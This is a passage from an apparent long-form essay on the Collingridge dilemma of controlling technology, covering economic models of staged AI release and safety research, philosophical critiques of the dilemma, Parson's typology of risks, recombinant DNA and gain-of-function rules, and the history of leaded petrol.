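1. If the expected harm to society is greater than the benefit, the regulator allows release only to a limited number of users. It sets the number by weighing what the test might reveal against the harm it might do.
2. After seeing the results, the regulator approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

In their model, this produces the best possible outcome without the regulator having to know what developers believe. They report that when they first presented the work, some people found it implausible that firms would restrict a release to learn about its risks. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with its Claude Mythos model. If a release cannot be reversed, however, Guerreiro and colleagues find that testing by limited release has no value, and the regulator should permit products whose expected benefit exceeds their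 expected harm and forbid the rest.

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume the opposite, that nobody can ever scale a technology back. In their model, a firm learns both from expanding and from waiting, and the regulator does not know how the firm learns. The regulator sets a maximum speed of expansion, equal to the speed it would choose if it were in charge, given what it knows. It revises this limit as evidence arrives.

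This "adaptive speed limit" relies on the firm knowing at least as much as the regulator and worrying less about harm. If even that firm chooses to hold back, it has probably learned something that makes caution sensible, and society benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case, however the firm learns. Under certain conditions, it is also the only rule with this property that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The result is strong because it does not require choosing between Acemoglu and Lensman's account of learning and Gans's. However, the regulator must be able to measure a technology's scale and enforce a limit on it. The rule also guarantees only the best worst case, so another rule could do better if the regulator knew how firms learn.

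### Catastrophe, rivals and politics

In all these models, time or use reveals how harmful a technology is. Delay can also give people time to make it safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, developing more capable models and doing safety research. The regulator wants to limit the monthly chance of a catastrophe to about 1%. It also wants to delay each advance by no more than twelve months, so that a rival cannot take the lead.

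The company can do both only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. In Gan's main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, so the company has 30 months in all. It would need at least 17 months to meet the safety limit, even with all its computing power on safety research. If that research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the company cannot keep both promises under any policy.

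If productivity is somewhat higher, one way to keep them is to do safety research first and then develop at the original pace. Because computing power keeps growing, the company can later repeat its original development schedule with a smaller share of its computing power and use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which this works, Gan calculates an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these percentages show how the quantities are related and are not estimates of the actual danger.

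Gan represents the rival only as a deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a competitor directly, and its leader can pause alone for about twelve months before the follower overtakes it. That figure is largely an input, since the model is fitted to a twelve-month catch-up time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which more time on safety research raises the chance of a good outcome, and deploying with no testing almost guarantees a bad one. The competitors would all benefit from waiting, but each also has to consider what it loses if another deploys first. A single planner, like the one in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, does not have this problem.

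Rivalry can also make countries too slow. If people learn only from use, each country would prefer another to try the technology first. In the worked example, waiting is worth 7 instead of 1 to a country that can learn by watching its neighbour. But if every country waits, none of them learns anything. Gans briefly mentions this problem as a reason to expect too little learning.

These models mostly leave out politics. Their planners stop when the evidence favors stopping, if they still can. Real governments face companies, workers and customers who want to continue and may dispute the evidence. The models also treat the difficulty of stopping as fixed. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model each sector has a constant chance of being trapped, and Gans considers only adoption that is freely reversible or completely irreversible. Collingridge argued that stopping becomes harder while people wait for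 evidence. Suppose the country in the worked example believes quitting will cost 2. Adopting now appears worth 7.4, which is more than the value of waiting for knowledge that will arrive anyway. If users and firms have raised the cost to 12 by the time the harm is clear, adopting was worth only 4.4, and the country should have waited.

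## The case that the dilemma is badly posed

Several philosophers and sociologists reject a picture that Collingridge's dilemma seems to rely on, in which someone stands apart from a technology and could change it if they knew what to change. The planner in the economists' models, who decides how much of a technology society should have, is a similar figure. If these critics are right, part of the difficulty comes from how Collingridge described the problem.

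### Steering from outside

Critics from Johnston in 1984 to the philosopher Asle Kiran in 2012 have read Collingridge as an "externalist", Genus and Stirling report, meaning that he separates technology from society too sharply. Kiran (2011), in *Responsible design*, explains that externalists define the two independently, and proposes that each helps to define the other. The argument against Collingridge runs roughly like this:

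1. The dilemma asks when a society can control a technology.
2. That question assumes that the technology is one thing and the society another, so that the society can act on it.
3. In fact, people work out what a technology is for while they make and use it, and using it changes them.
4. So there is no separate object to steer, early or late.

Sociologists often illustrate the third step with the bicycle. In the 1870s, athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and dangerous. Many women and older riders considered the same machine unsafe, and their needs helped produce the low bicycle that people still ride. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who told this history in the 1980s, wanted philosophers to adopt "more realistic models of both science and technology". *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* quotes this demand and adds that critics have also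 faulted Ellul and Winner for describing technology in ways that do not fit the evidence.

The mistake can have practical effects. Kiran (2012), in *Does responsible innovation presuppose design instrumentalism?*, examines a Dutch telecare project, in which health workers look after patients at home through a communications link. Designers who think of the equipment as a finished object try to settle the ethical questions in advance, through technical requirements. Kiran recommends leaving patients and staff some freedom to shape how they use it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* similarly objects that most influential Americans describe AI as more or less out of control. That description implies that people can only adapt and put up "guardrails", and it overlooks the possibility of designing AI differently.

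Collingridge replied to Johnston in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling find this reply a little defensive, but Collingridge's case studies support it. In the hedging circle, for example, technology and society shape each other. Planners build power stations to meet a forecast, and households then change their habits to use the electricity.

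The second step of the argument is also doubtful, because people can influence something they belong to. Central bankers are part of the economy, but they change it when they raise interest rates. If people and technologies adjust to each other, changing an old technology also means changing people, which is what Collingridge meant by entrenchment. The critics have therefore given a fuller account of why late control is hard.

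They usefully add that users have some power too. A nurse who finds a better way to use a telecare system has changed the technology after its release, at almost no cost. This works when equipment leaves its users some choice, which is another reason to prefer flexible designs. Genus and Stirling also suggest replacing the language of "control" with words such as "care" and "solidarity". That might change who takes part in a decision, but it would not reduce the cost of closing a reactor.

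### Judging research by its purposes

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt reject all three assumptions they find in the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and power. They think these no longer fit a world of "technoscience", research that aims at practical capabilities from the start. Nordmann explains the term by contrasting physics with pharmacology. Physicists who look for a new particle take great trouble to show that their apparatus did not create it, but pharmacologists who make a chemical to widen arteries have no such worry because they intend to make something new.

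Liebert and Schmidt compare the older outlook to that of an engineer who observes, predicts and adjusts a machine tool's behaviour from the outside. They think Collingridge's straight path from research to market leaves out feedback between the people involved. They also think people can judge a programme's purposes before it has any consequences, as in their prospective assessment. They give researchers some of the power that Collingridge gave to lawmakers.

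The point about timing is correct but only slightly weakens the dilemma. A software company may revise a product every week in response to its users, so the product has no single early stage. But other firms can still build on one of its features until removing it would break their own products. The dilemma requires only that dependence on a technology grows faster than knowledge of its harms.

When power is spread among researchers, those working from within can add options fairly easily but find it hard to stop a risky technique. Suppose, for illustration, that ten laboratories work independently on such a technique, and each has an 80% chance of deciding to drop it. The chance that all ten drop it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each has a 20% chance of finding a safer alternative, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

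The argument about knowledge is the most important of the three because it directly challenges the claim that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it can still be changed. It is strong for a project like fusion, where people could see decades ahead that the plant would probably be inflexible, but weak when a good aim leads to an unexpected harm, as with CFCs.

Purpose-driven research is also probably not new enough to make Collingridge out of date. Nordmann counts pharmacy, forestry and even alchemy as technosciences, and thinks the main change is in the prestige of such work. Liebert and Schmidt themselves do not believe anyone can eliminate the dilemma completely.

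### Knowledge that never reaches the decision

In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) criticizes the dilemma for identifying a timing problem "without explaining the epistemic mechanisms that produce it", that is, why the necessary knowledge is missing. He argues that somebody in a software company often has the relevant facts before release, but three obstacles keep those facts from reaching the people who decide.

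The facts are scattered among different people: a developer may know that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, while a manager knows who the users are and what they have to fear. People also fail to recognise what their knowledge means, so the developer sees the 72 hours as an ordinary technical compromise and never connects it with privacy. If the developer does raise a concern, colleagues may discount it because they regard privacy as somebody else's field.

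Suppose, for illustration, that half of all potential warnings get past each of the three obstacles. Only 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) would then reach the decision. Even if ethics training completely removed the recognition obstacle, only 25% would get through. Gogoll likewise concludes that neither training nor review boards nor reporting channels can close the gap alone.

This both supports and limits what Liebert and Schmidt say about researchers. Insiders do have early knowledge, but they may not understand its importance, and others may not listen to them. Gogoll's case rests on theories of organisation and earlier studies of practitioners, so it is better evidence that these obstacles exist than of how much harm they cause. Still, it weakens the knowledge horn of the dilemma. Some harms may seem unforeseeable only because nobody pieced together what different employees knew. A company can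 work on that before release, although it cannot collect knowledge that none of its employees has.

### Changing the world without shaping the future

Nordmann's objection is more radical, because he thinks people should stop looking for a solution. Advocates of early shaping disagree about whether to intervene "upstream", before research begins, or "midstream", while it is going on, but they all want to find the right moment. At that moment, people would have to know enough about distant outcomes to turn side effects into results they had agreed on beforehand. But people can act only in the present, he argues, and the future is not available to them.

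He considers this an ordinary fact of human life, and a dilemma only "in a rather trivial sense". Someone who sees it as a problem to solve has begun to treat the future as something to design, like a machine or a material. In his view, technology assessment then shares the overconfidence of the research it is supposed to criticise.

Nordmann argues that people create the conditions in which the future will happen but do not decide what it will be. He uses an example from the philosopher John Dupré to answer the obvious objection that people must be able to shape the future because they produce it. Humans have altered their surroundings so much that they have changed the conditions of their own evolution, but they do not control how they evolve.

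Nordmann still thinks that politics and technology can change the world. Societies try something new, watch what happens and keep adjusting. For example, a town might close a street because drivers keep hitting children there, and reopen it if traffic gets worse elsewhere. The town would be dealing with a present problem. If it closed the street to bring about a particular kind of city in 2060, it would be trying to shape the future.

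Trying, watching and adjusting is very close to Collingridge's own method. He too rejected forecasting, and Nordmann concedes in a footnote that Collingridge did not hope to grasp the future through knowledge. So the objection applies mainly to people who cite the dilemma and then look for the right moment to intervene. Nordmann suspects it also applies to Liebert and Schmidt, although they distinguish between controlling research from outside and gently shaping it from within.

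One part of the objection does apply to Collingridge, because he wanted people to pay now for the ability to change course later. The planners spend 20% more on small power stations because demand may turn out differently in six years. If they could not consider the future, they would have no reason to spend the money. But Nordmann's method also requires people to consider the future, because the town can adjust only if its first step was reversible, and somebody has to make sure of that beforehand. A society that tries a technology, watches for thirty years and then finds that it cannot adjust faces the control horn of the dilemma.

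"Shaping the future" also has a strong and a weak meaning. Nobody can determine the future in detail, but people constantly make some outcomes more likely than others. For instance, a vaccination programme makes measles rarer ten years later. Collingridge's argument depends only on this weaker kind of influence.

Nordmann proposes a "forensics of wishing", in which investigators would study the hopes that already guide research, using laboratories, popular culture and the plans of funding bodies as evidence. They would ask what picture of a good life a promise contains, without estimating whether or when anyone will fulfil it. For example, a promise of medicine that detects every disease before its symptoms implies patients who live under constant observation, and people can already discuss whether they want that. This approach would also avoid making speculative promises look more credible,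 which Nordmann suspects has been the main effect of assessing nanomedicine.

In *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology*, Meckel, Hacker and colleagues (2025) agree that uncertainty is more than a temporary gap in knowledge. They compare regulation to measurement in quantum physics, which helps determine the result it records. The sensible point in this comparison is that regulators change a technology by regulating it. For example, firms may redesign a product to fall just outside a rule, which makes earlier evidence about the product less useful.

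Meckel and colleagues illustrate a better approach with a "Quantum Risk Simulator", software that would replace fixed risk categories with probability distributions and keep updating them. It would probably be an improvement where people can list the possible outcomes. Under ignorance, when they can't, it has the same weakness as the Bayesian methods Collingridge rejected. Meckel and colleagues warn that the simulator could create a false sense of security. They also admit that human uncertainty usually comes from limited knowledge, while quantum uncertainty is part of nature, so the physics does little to support their conclusions about government.

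### Values that change with the technology

Collingridge assumed that people would recognise a harm once it appeared, which Winner's "reverse adaptation" already put in doubt. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, also question this assumption, because a technology can change the values people use to judge it. In their version of the dilemma, nobody knows early on how a technology will affect those values, and by the time its effects on society and morality are clearer, the technology is harder to guide.

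*Beyond checklists* (Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek, 2015) gives several examples of such changes. The contraceptive pill separated sex from having children, which contributed to a growing acceptance of same-sex relationships. An assessor in 1960 who listed the pill's moral effects by the standards of the day would have missed that effect and, had they foreseen it, might have counted it as a harm. In telecare, some doctors had no objection to how well the equipment worked but refused to use it because it transferred part of their responsibility to a monitoring centre and so changed what it meant to be a doctor.

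Kudina and Verbeek studied a change of this kind while it was happening, in response to Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and a small display. Google began selling Glass to selected testers in 2013 and stopped selling it to the public in January 2015. Kudina and Verbeek read online discussions of Glass to see how people talked about privacy. They found that people gave privacy new meanings in response to the device, as well as applying the ideas they already had. To take an invented example, someone who had always thought of privacy as keeping letters and bank details secret might realise that it also includes sitting in a café without wondering whether a stranger is filming.

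Kudina and Verbeek propose using studies like this as a modest form of anticipation. Researchers would watch people encounter a technology, record how they redefine the values at stake, and inform designers and regulators while the technology can still change. Kudina and Verbeek prefer this to writing scenarios about future morality, which they consider too speculative, and to treating a technology's introduction as a social experiment, which they think gives up on anticipation.

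Reading online comments is a good way to discover meanings that survey designers would not have thought to ask about. It cannot show how common a view is, because commenters are self-selected. It also cannot show that a new meaning will last. Many people who discussed Glass had presumably never worn it, and might have thought differently after a year of daily use.

*Glass Half Empty*, an essay in the *UCLA Law Review*, draws almost the opposite lesson from the device, arguing that privacy law should lag behind technology. Writing, cameras, email and smartphones would all have seemed alarming because they preserve what would otherwise be forgotten, yet people adapted to them. On this view, early objections mostly express a dislike of change, and a law based on them would preserve values that people were about to revise.

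However, people's adaptation to a technology is weak evidence that it was harmless. Suppose 70% of people object to wearable cameras before they arrive, and a few years of use would reduce this to 20%. If the government bans the cameras, 70% will still approve of the ban, but if it permits them, 80% will come to approve of permitting them. Since a majority would approve of either decision afterwards, its approval cannot show which was better. Regulators could learn a little more by recording the early objections and later checking whether people had answered them or had merely stopped noticing the problems.

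The best defence of Collingridge is that most people would still see many harms as harms even if their values changed. Asbestos causes cancer, for example, and few people would come to regard that as acceptable. Value change matters much more for effects on privacy, work and personal relationships. Monitoring those effects is harder than he allowed, because the people looking for mistakes may gradually change their minds about what counts as a mistake.

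### What remains of the two horns

Liebert and Schmidt most weaken the claim that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it can still be changed, especially when combined with Gogoll's account of why organisations miss what their members know. Together they show that some early ignorance is avoidable, though mainly where the warning signs lie in a project's aims, its design or the facts its staff already have. Kudina and Verbeek strengthen the claim, because even a perfect forecast of what a technology would do might not reveal how its eventual users would judge it.

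These criticisms do little to weaken the control horn of the dilemma, the claim that a technology is hard to change once it is entrenched. The case against externalism adds that users can make some changes easily, but otherwise it mostly describes entrenchment in different terms. Nordmann gives good reasons to stop searching for a perfect moment to intervene, but Collingridge never recommended that search. Conceptual argument also cannot establish how often people learn of a harm while the technology is still easy to change, or how difficult or expensive late changes are. Answering those questions requires evidence about what happened with particular technologies.

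## When harms can be known in advance

Collingridge's argument does not apply to a technology whose harms people can work out while it is still easy to change. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, tries to explain why people can do this for some technologies but not others. He treats knowledge and control separately. Knowledge means understanding what the risks are, which activities cause them and what a remedy would do. Control takes technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. A society can manage a risk well even if it has plenty of one and little of the other.

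Parson sorts the experience of about forty years into six types of risk. He thinks societies have managed the first three in this table well and struggled with the last three. A mechanism of harm is the chain of causes through which an activity does damage.

| Type of risk | Knowledge | Control | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New technology, familiar mechanism of harm | Good | Late, but usually catches up | Exhaust fumes, factory waste |
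| System with precaution built in | Weak | Strong | Civil aviation, nuclear power |
| Hazard arising in research itself | Very weak | Very strong | Recombinant DNA, particle accelerators |
| Newly discovered mechanism of harm | Disputed at first | Weak, since the product is already in wide use | Smog, acid rain |
| Effects that depend on how people respond | Weak | Weak, since the behaviour is scattered | Smartphones |
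| Loosely defined technology | Weak | Easy to aim at the wrong thing | Nanotechnology, AI |

Parson chose the cases himself, and he warns that the groups overlap and leave out some risks. The groups help explain why some risks are easier to manage than others, but they cannot show how common each type is.

### New technologies with familiar harms

The inventor of a new engine may not know who will buy it, but can measure its exhaust on the first day and look up what carbon monoxide does to people. Parson points out that even a disruptive invention does not change the periodic table. He thinks most of the big successes in environmental, health and safety regulation have dealt with harms that could be known this way. His argument goes further than Croy's point about the electric car, because knowledge of a harm can come from a different technology.

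Even with familiar harms, regulators usually act late. Advocates of control often lose the first round or two, but their argument becomes easier to win as the source of pollution grows too large to dismiss and engineers show that cleaner designs are possible. Growth therefore strengthens the case for control even as it entrenches the technology. Late control works best when the remedy lets people keep the technology, as an exhaust filter lets them keep their cars. Parson adds that late control counts as a success only if the environment can recover from the damage done in the meantime.

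### Aviation and nuclear power

Serious failures of airliners and reactors are rare and have complicated causes, so neither calculation nor experience fully reveals the risks. Operators compensate with spare equipment, strict procedures and training. Few people object to strict safety rules in principle, because everyone can imagine a disaster. Parson suspects that the rules are sometimes stricter than they would need to be if people fully understood the risks.

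For aviation, he cites a 2016 report by the International Civil Aviation Organization that shows a long decline in fatal accidents. His nuclear figures come from several sources:

- **Three Mile Island, 1979.** The public received so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Parson cites a 1990 study of cancer near the plant.
- **Chernobyl, 1986.** About 35 people died soon afterwards from injuries and acute radiation exposure. The Chernobyl Forum, a United Nations group, projected about 4,000 later deaths from cancer.
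- **Fukushima, 2011.** Projected radiation deaths among the public round to zero, and among about 150 workers with higher doses there may be one or two. The evacuation itself killed roughly fifty ill and elderly people. Parson relies on a 2013 report by the United Nations radiation committee and a 2012 article in *Nature*.

The Chernobyl projection is the most disputed of these. Parson notes that the same United Nations committee had earlier estimated 10,000 deaths. He also says the 4,000 deaths would occur among roughly five million people, but the Forum's figure covered about 600,000 of the most heavily exposed. In 2006 the World Health Organization's experts projected about 5,000 more deaths among the five million, for a total of roughly 9,000.

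Researchers can't count the deaths caused by radiation, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other. They estimate the number by multiplying each group's dose by an assumed risk. If five million people each have an extra one in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer, the estimate is 5,000 deaths. A researcher who thinks low doses are half as dangerous will estimate 2,500, and one who thinks they are harmless will estimate none.

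Parson compares these numbers with deaths from air pollution by American coal-fired power stations, which the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, estimated at 23,600 in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010. He suggests that the United States could replace its coal plants with Soviet-style reactors, suffer up to three Chernobyls a year and still save thousands of lives. But by his own figures, three Chernobyls would kill about 12,100 people, only about 1,100 fewer than coal did in 2010. If each Chernobyl killed 9,000 people, one a year would kill fewer people than coal did in 2010, but two would kill more. That is still a strong result for nuclear power, which has had one such accident in its history. But deaths are only part of the damage, since Chernobyl and Fukushima each drove more than 100,000 people from their homes.

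Parson's conclusion applies only to the operation of reactors. He regards radioactive waste and the diversion of nuclear material to weapons as serious risks that still lack comparable precautions. A good safety record also doesn't answer Collingridge's question of how expensive it is to give a technology up, which Germany faced when it decided to close its reactors.

Where disasters are rare, a good record may also reflect luck. If the world's reactors had a 2% chance each year of an accident much worse than Chernobyl, there would still be a 45% chance of forty years without one (0.98⁴⁰). Aviation provides much better evidence because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per flight would produce dozens of crashes annually. Parson accepts that a few decades may be too short to judge nuclear power, although smaller failures provide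 some evidence about how larger ones would develop.

### Recombinant DNA

The luck problem is worse for research that might cause a catastrophe the first time anyone tries it. Before large particle accelerators opened at Brookhaven in New York and CERN near Geneva, a few physicists took seriously the idea that collisions inside them might start a process that destroyed the Earth, though others thought this impossible. Experts assessed the risk, and the experiments went ahead without catastrophe. Parson admits that this may have been either good risk management or a formality followed by a lucky gamble.

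But a few funders and a small community of scientists can stop research. In the 1970s, before the government had written the rules for gene splicing that Morone and Woodhouse describe, some molecular biologists feared that escaping bacteria would carry genes for cancer or drug resistance. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to put off the experiments the group considered most worrying. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium.

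The following February, about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and sixteen journalists present. A majority concluded that the research should resume under strict rules. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia traces the 1976 guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which banned some experiments and set containment requirements, to this meeting.

The NIH took longer to relax the guidelines than it might have, partly because people treated them almost as a fixed code and Congress seemed ready to create a new regulator, but it then relaxed them quickly in the early 1980s. This caution probably delayed the research by two or three years at most.

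The moratorium is good evidence that early control can be easy, since no industry yet depended on the technique and one agency could set conditions for much of the work. It is weaker evidence of foresight, because the epidemics that people feared never came. The scientists had only a plausible mechanism of harm, but this was enough for them to identify which experiments to stop and what to test. They could act on a suspicion and relax the rules when the evidence went against it.

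The guidelines are still in force, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them. The current rules apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The new policy would also cover natural pathogens and toxins, while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. This would shift the focus of the rules from a new technique towards what can make people ill. An unaltered plague bacterium, for example, would come under the same policy as a genetically engineered one.

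### The pause on gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus or other agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. They hope to learn how dangerous strains might evolve and to prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered agent could escape and start the kind of pandemic the scientists want to prevent.

The controversy grew in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell writes in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that researchers working on the virus voluntarily halted their experiments until January 2013. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding work to make flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted this pause in December 2017 and reviewed proposals case by case instead. Applicants had to show that no safer method could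 answer the same question as well, according to BuzzFeed News' *The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses*.

The Covid-19 pandemic reopened the argument over risky pathogen research. In May 2024 the White House increased the number of studies that needed special review (Science, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). An executive order overrode those rules a year later, and the NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", the order's term. A replacement policy was due within months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without one.

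The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, or has a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent easier to transmit, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. An independent body must review research that might produce one of the seven outcomes. The ban does not cover privately funded work, and it mostly exempts research done entirely on computers. Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes for researchers, still described the affected NIH projects as paused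 until NIH set its requirements.

These repeated changes have had drawbacks. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that earlier rules had already delayed or discouraged lower-risk studies of flu and coronaviruses. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the 2026 policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who wants stricter controls, told Reardon (2026) in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive".

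Everyone understands how a deadly, contagious virus would do harm, so this dispute is mostly about how likely an escape is and how useful the research would be. If ten laboratories do such work for twenty years, and each has a 0.1% chance of an escape per year, the chance of at least one escape is about 18%. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, it is about 2%. Nobody has enough experience to choose confidently between such figures. The biologists of the 1970s could test their fears with weakened bacteria, but in gain-of-function research the dangerous property is often what the experiment is meant to produce. The government could act early because the mechanism was known, but people still disagree about what the rules should be.

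### Harms that are harder to foresee

Nearly all of the most difficult environmental disputes of the past half century began when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm. Cars had long been common in Los Angeles when the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed in the 1950s how their emissions turned into smog. CFCs were also in wide use by the time chemists discovered in the 1970s that they could destroy ozone. In the 1960s Rachel Carson publicised how certain pesticides accumulate in animals' fat, and thirty years later researchers discovered a second mechanism, finding that some of the same chemicals could disrupt hormones at much lower concentrations.

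A technology is also harder to control when it causes harm through a newly discovered mechanism. Scientists have honest doubts about the mechanism at first, companies whose products are at risk add their own objections, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart. Parson doesn't count climate change among these cases because scientists had known its basic mechanism for more than a century. He thinks interests opposed to controls manufactured most of the later controversy.

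Other effects are hard to foresee because they depend on what people do with a technology. Parson's simplest example is the rebound effect. When cars use less fuel, driving costs less, so people drive more and lose up to a third of the saving. An engineer can measure a car's fuel consumption before it goes on sale, but not the extra trips. The effects of smartphones are even harder to foresee, because an assessor could not have predicted from their materials or electronics how they would affect teenagers' social lives. Controlling such effects usually means controlling behaviour, which is difficult to monitor, and the controls can restrict people's freedom.

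The difficulty increases when one name covers many different things. Parson puts AI in this group, along with synthetic biology, nanotechnology and several others. A single rule for AI would have to cover both a spam filter and a system that guides weapons, and would probably be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Researchers easily got around clumsy laws against cloning by changing their methods slightly. Asking what is known about a particular harm from a particular use of AI makes more sense than asking whether people understand AI's harms in general. The term "gain-of-function" has begun to cause the same trouble, although Parson had tentatively placed that research among the well-managed risks.

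### Why the mechanism matters more than the technology's age

Parson expects the newness of a mechanism of harm to predict difficulty and delay better than the newness of the technology. His cases support him fairly well. Biologists identified and contained a possible danger from gene splicing when the technique was only a few years old. CFCs had been sold for more than forty years before anyone knew they could damage the ozone layer. An assessor who judged by age alone would have worried more about gene splicing than about CFCs.

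Collingridge was right that harms are hard to foresee early when they work in ways nobody has yet discovered, and largely right about harms that depend on how millions of people will behave. He was too pessimistic about new products that release known poisons. Aviation and nuclear power also show that a technology can be controlled well despite incomplete knowledge if operators can build in wide safety margins.

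When a technology causes harm in a way that is already understood, people can act early, but they may not. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in the 1920s several experts warned against putting it in petrol, but companies went on selling leaded petrol for decades.

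## Removing harmful chemicals: leaded petrol and CFCs

Leaded petrol and CFCs were used almost everywhere when governments began removing them, and both removals succeeded. They are therefore a good test of the control horn, the claim that late change is expensive, difficult and slow. Thomas Midgley of General Motors found the lead additive in 1921 and led the small team that developed CFCs as refrigerants in 1928.

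Four measurements allow a comparison between these removals and others:

1. The years from the first credible warning to the first lasting national rule. A warning counts as credible if a qualified person tells officials or other scientists what the harm would be and how it would come about.
2. The years from that rule to the end of ordinary sales.
3. The cost, set against the benefits where someone has estimated them.
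4. The circumstances that made removal possible.

### Why General Motors chose lead

Engine knock limited how far engineers could compress the fuel, and so how much power they could get from it. Midgley looked for a cure from 1916 to 1921. He found 143 substances that worked, according to *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (McEvoy, 1979). One was tetraethyl lead, and two to four grams per gallon of petrol was enough.

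The additive was cheap, at a penny per gallon treated, and promised to be very profitable. According to Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, Midgley calculated that leaded petrol could take a fifth of the market and earn three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

Ordinary alcohol also prevented knock. According to Kovarik's online history, also called *ETHYL*, a blend with 15–20% ethanol performed about as well as petrol with three grams of the lead additive. Two months before the discovery of the lead additive, Midgley had driven a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on a 30% alcohol blend and praised the fuel to a meeting of engineers. He thought the drawback was price, because alcohol made from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. General Motors also couldn't control the supply of alcohol, because anyone could distil it.

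By April 1925, after the companies had invested in lead, Midgley was telling chemists that no other material would prevent engine knock. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes a government report from that spring that was printed but not released. The report found that about two dozen industrial countries routinely used other anti-knock fuels, mostly alcohol blends.

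### The warnings of the 1920s

In 1922, before the fuel went on sale, a chemistry professor named Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger near the ground on busy streets and endanger public health. The Surgeon General asked the companies whether they had considered this. Midgley replied that they had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

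Sales of leaded petrol began in February 1923. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation the following year and kept the word "lead" out of its name and advertising. In October 1924, workers making the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five died within days. Needleman and Gee count at least six more deaths at the two other plants that made the additive, while Kovarik's figures for all three plants add up to nineteen deaths. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel. In May 1925 its makers suspended sales while the Surgeon General held a conference.

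This was an unusually good opportunity to control a technology. Leaded petrol was two years old and already off the market, an alternative existed, and prominent doctors were explaining the danger. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. He was describing the same dilemma that Collingridge described 55 years later, and there was still time to avoid it.

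The conference lasted less than seven hours. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired to study the poisonings, promised that the companies would stop selling the fuel if anyone showed that it actually endangered the public. He argued that nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinion. A doctor who had treated some of the workers instead wanted sales to wait until someone had shown the fuel to be safe.

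Kehoe's rule prevailed. A committee spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers and reported "no good grounds" for a ban. Its members warned that wider use or longer exposure might still cause chronic disease, and they wanted Congress to pay for long-term research, which the Public Health Service never carried out.

### Kehoe's hold on the science

Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains why Kehoe's rule suited the industry so well. If the fuel was harmless, the companies would have been right to sell it. If it was harmful, they could still sell it for the long time it would take to prove this, especially if they controlled most of the evidence. The public would bear the risk in the meantime.

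The companies controlled the evidence. The lead industry built Kehoe a laboratory in Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director. For about forty years, the industry paid for virtually all research on the additive. Kehoe described his laboratory as "the only source of new information" on safe levels of lead. Collingridge called this kind of dominance the "Kehoe problem", according to Genus and Stirling.

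Kehoe first compared workers who handled the additive with other workers in the same factory. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was a normal part of the body. Critics pointed out that everyone in the factory was breathing the fumes, so he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead there too. He decided that lead was natural and that it harmed people only above a threshold of 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood.

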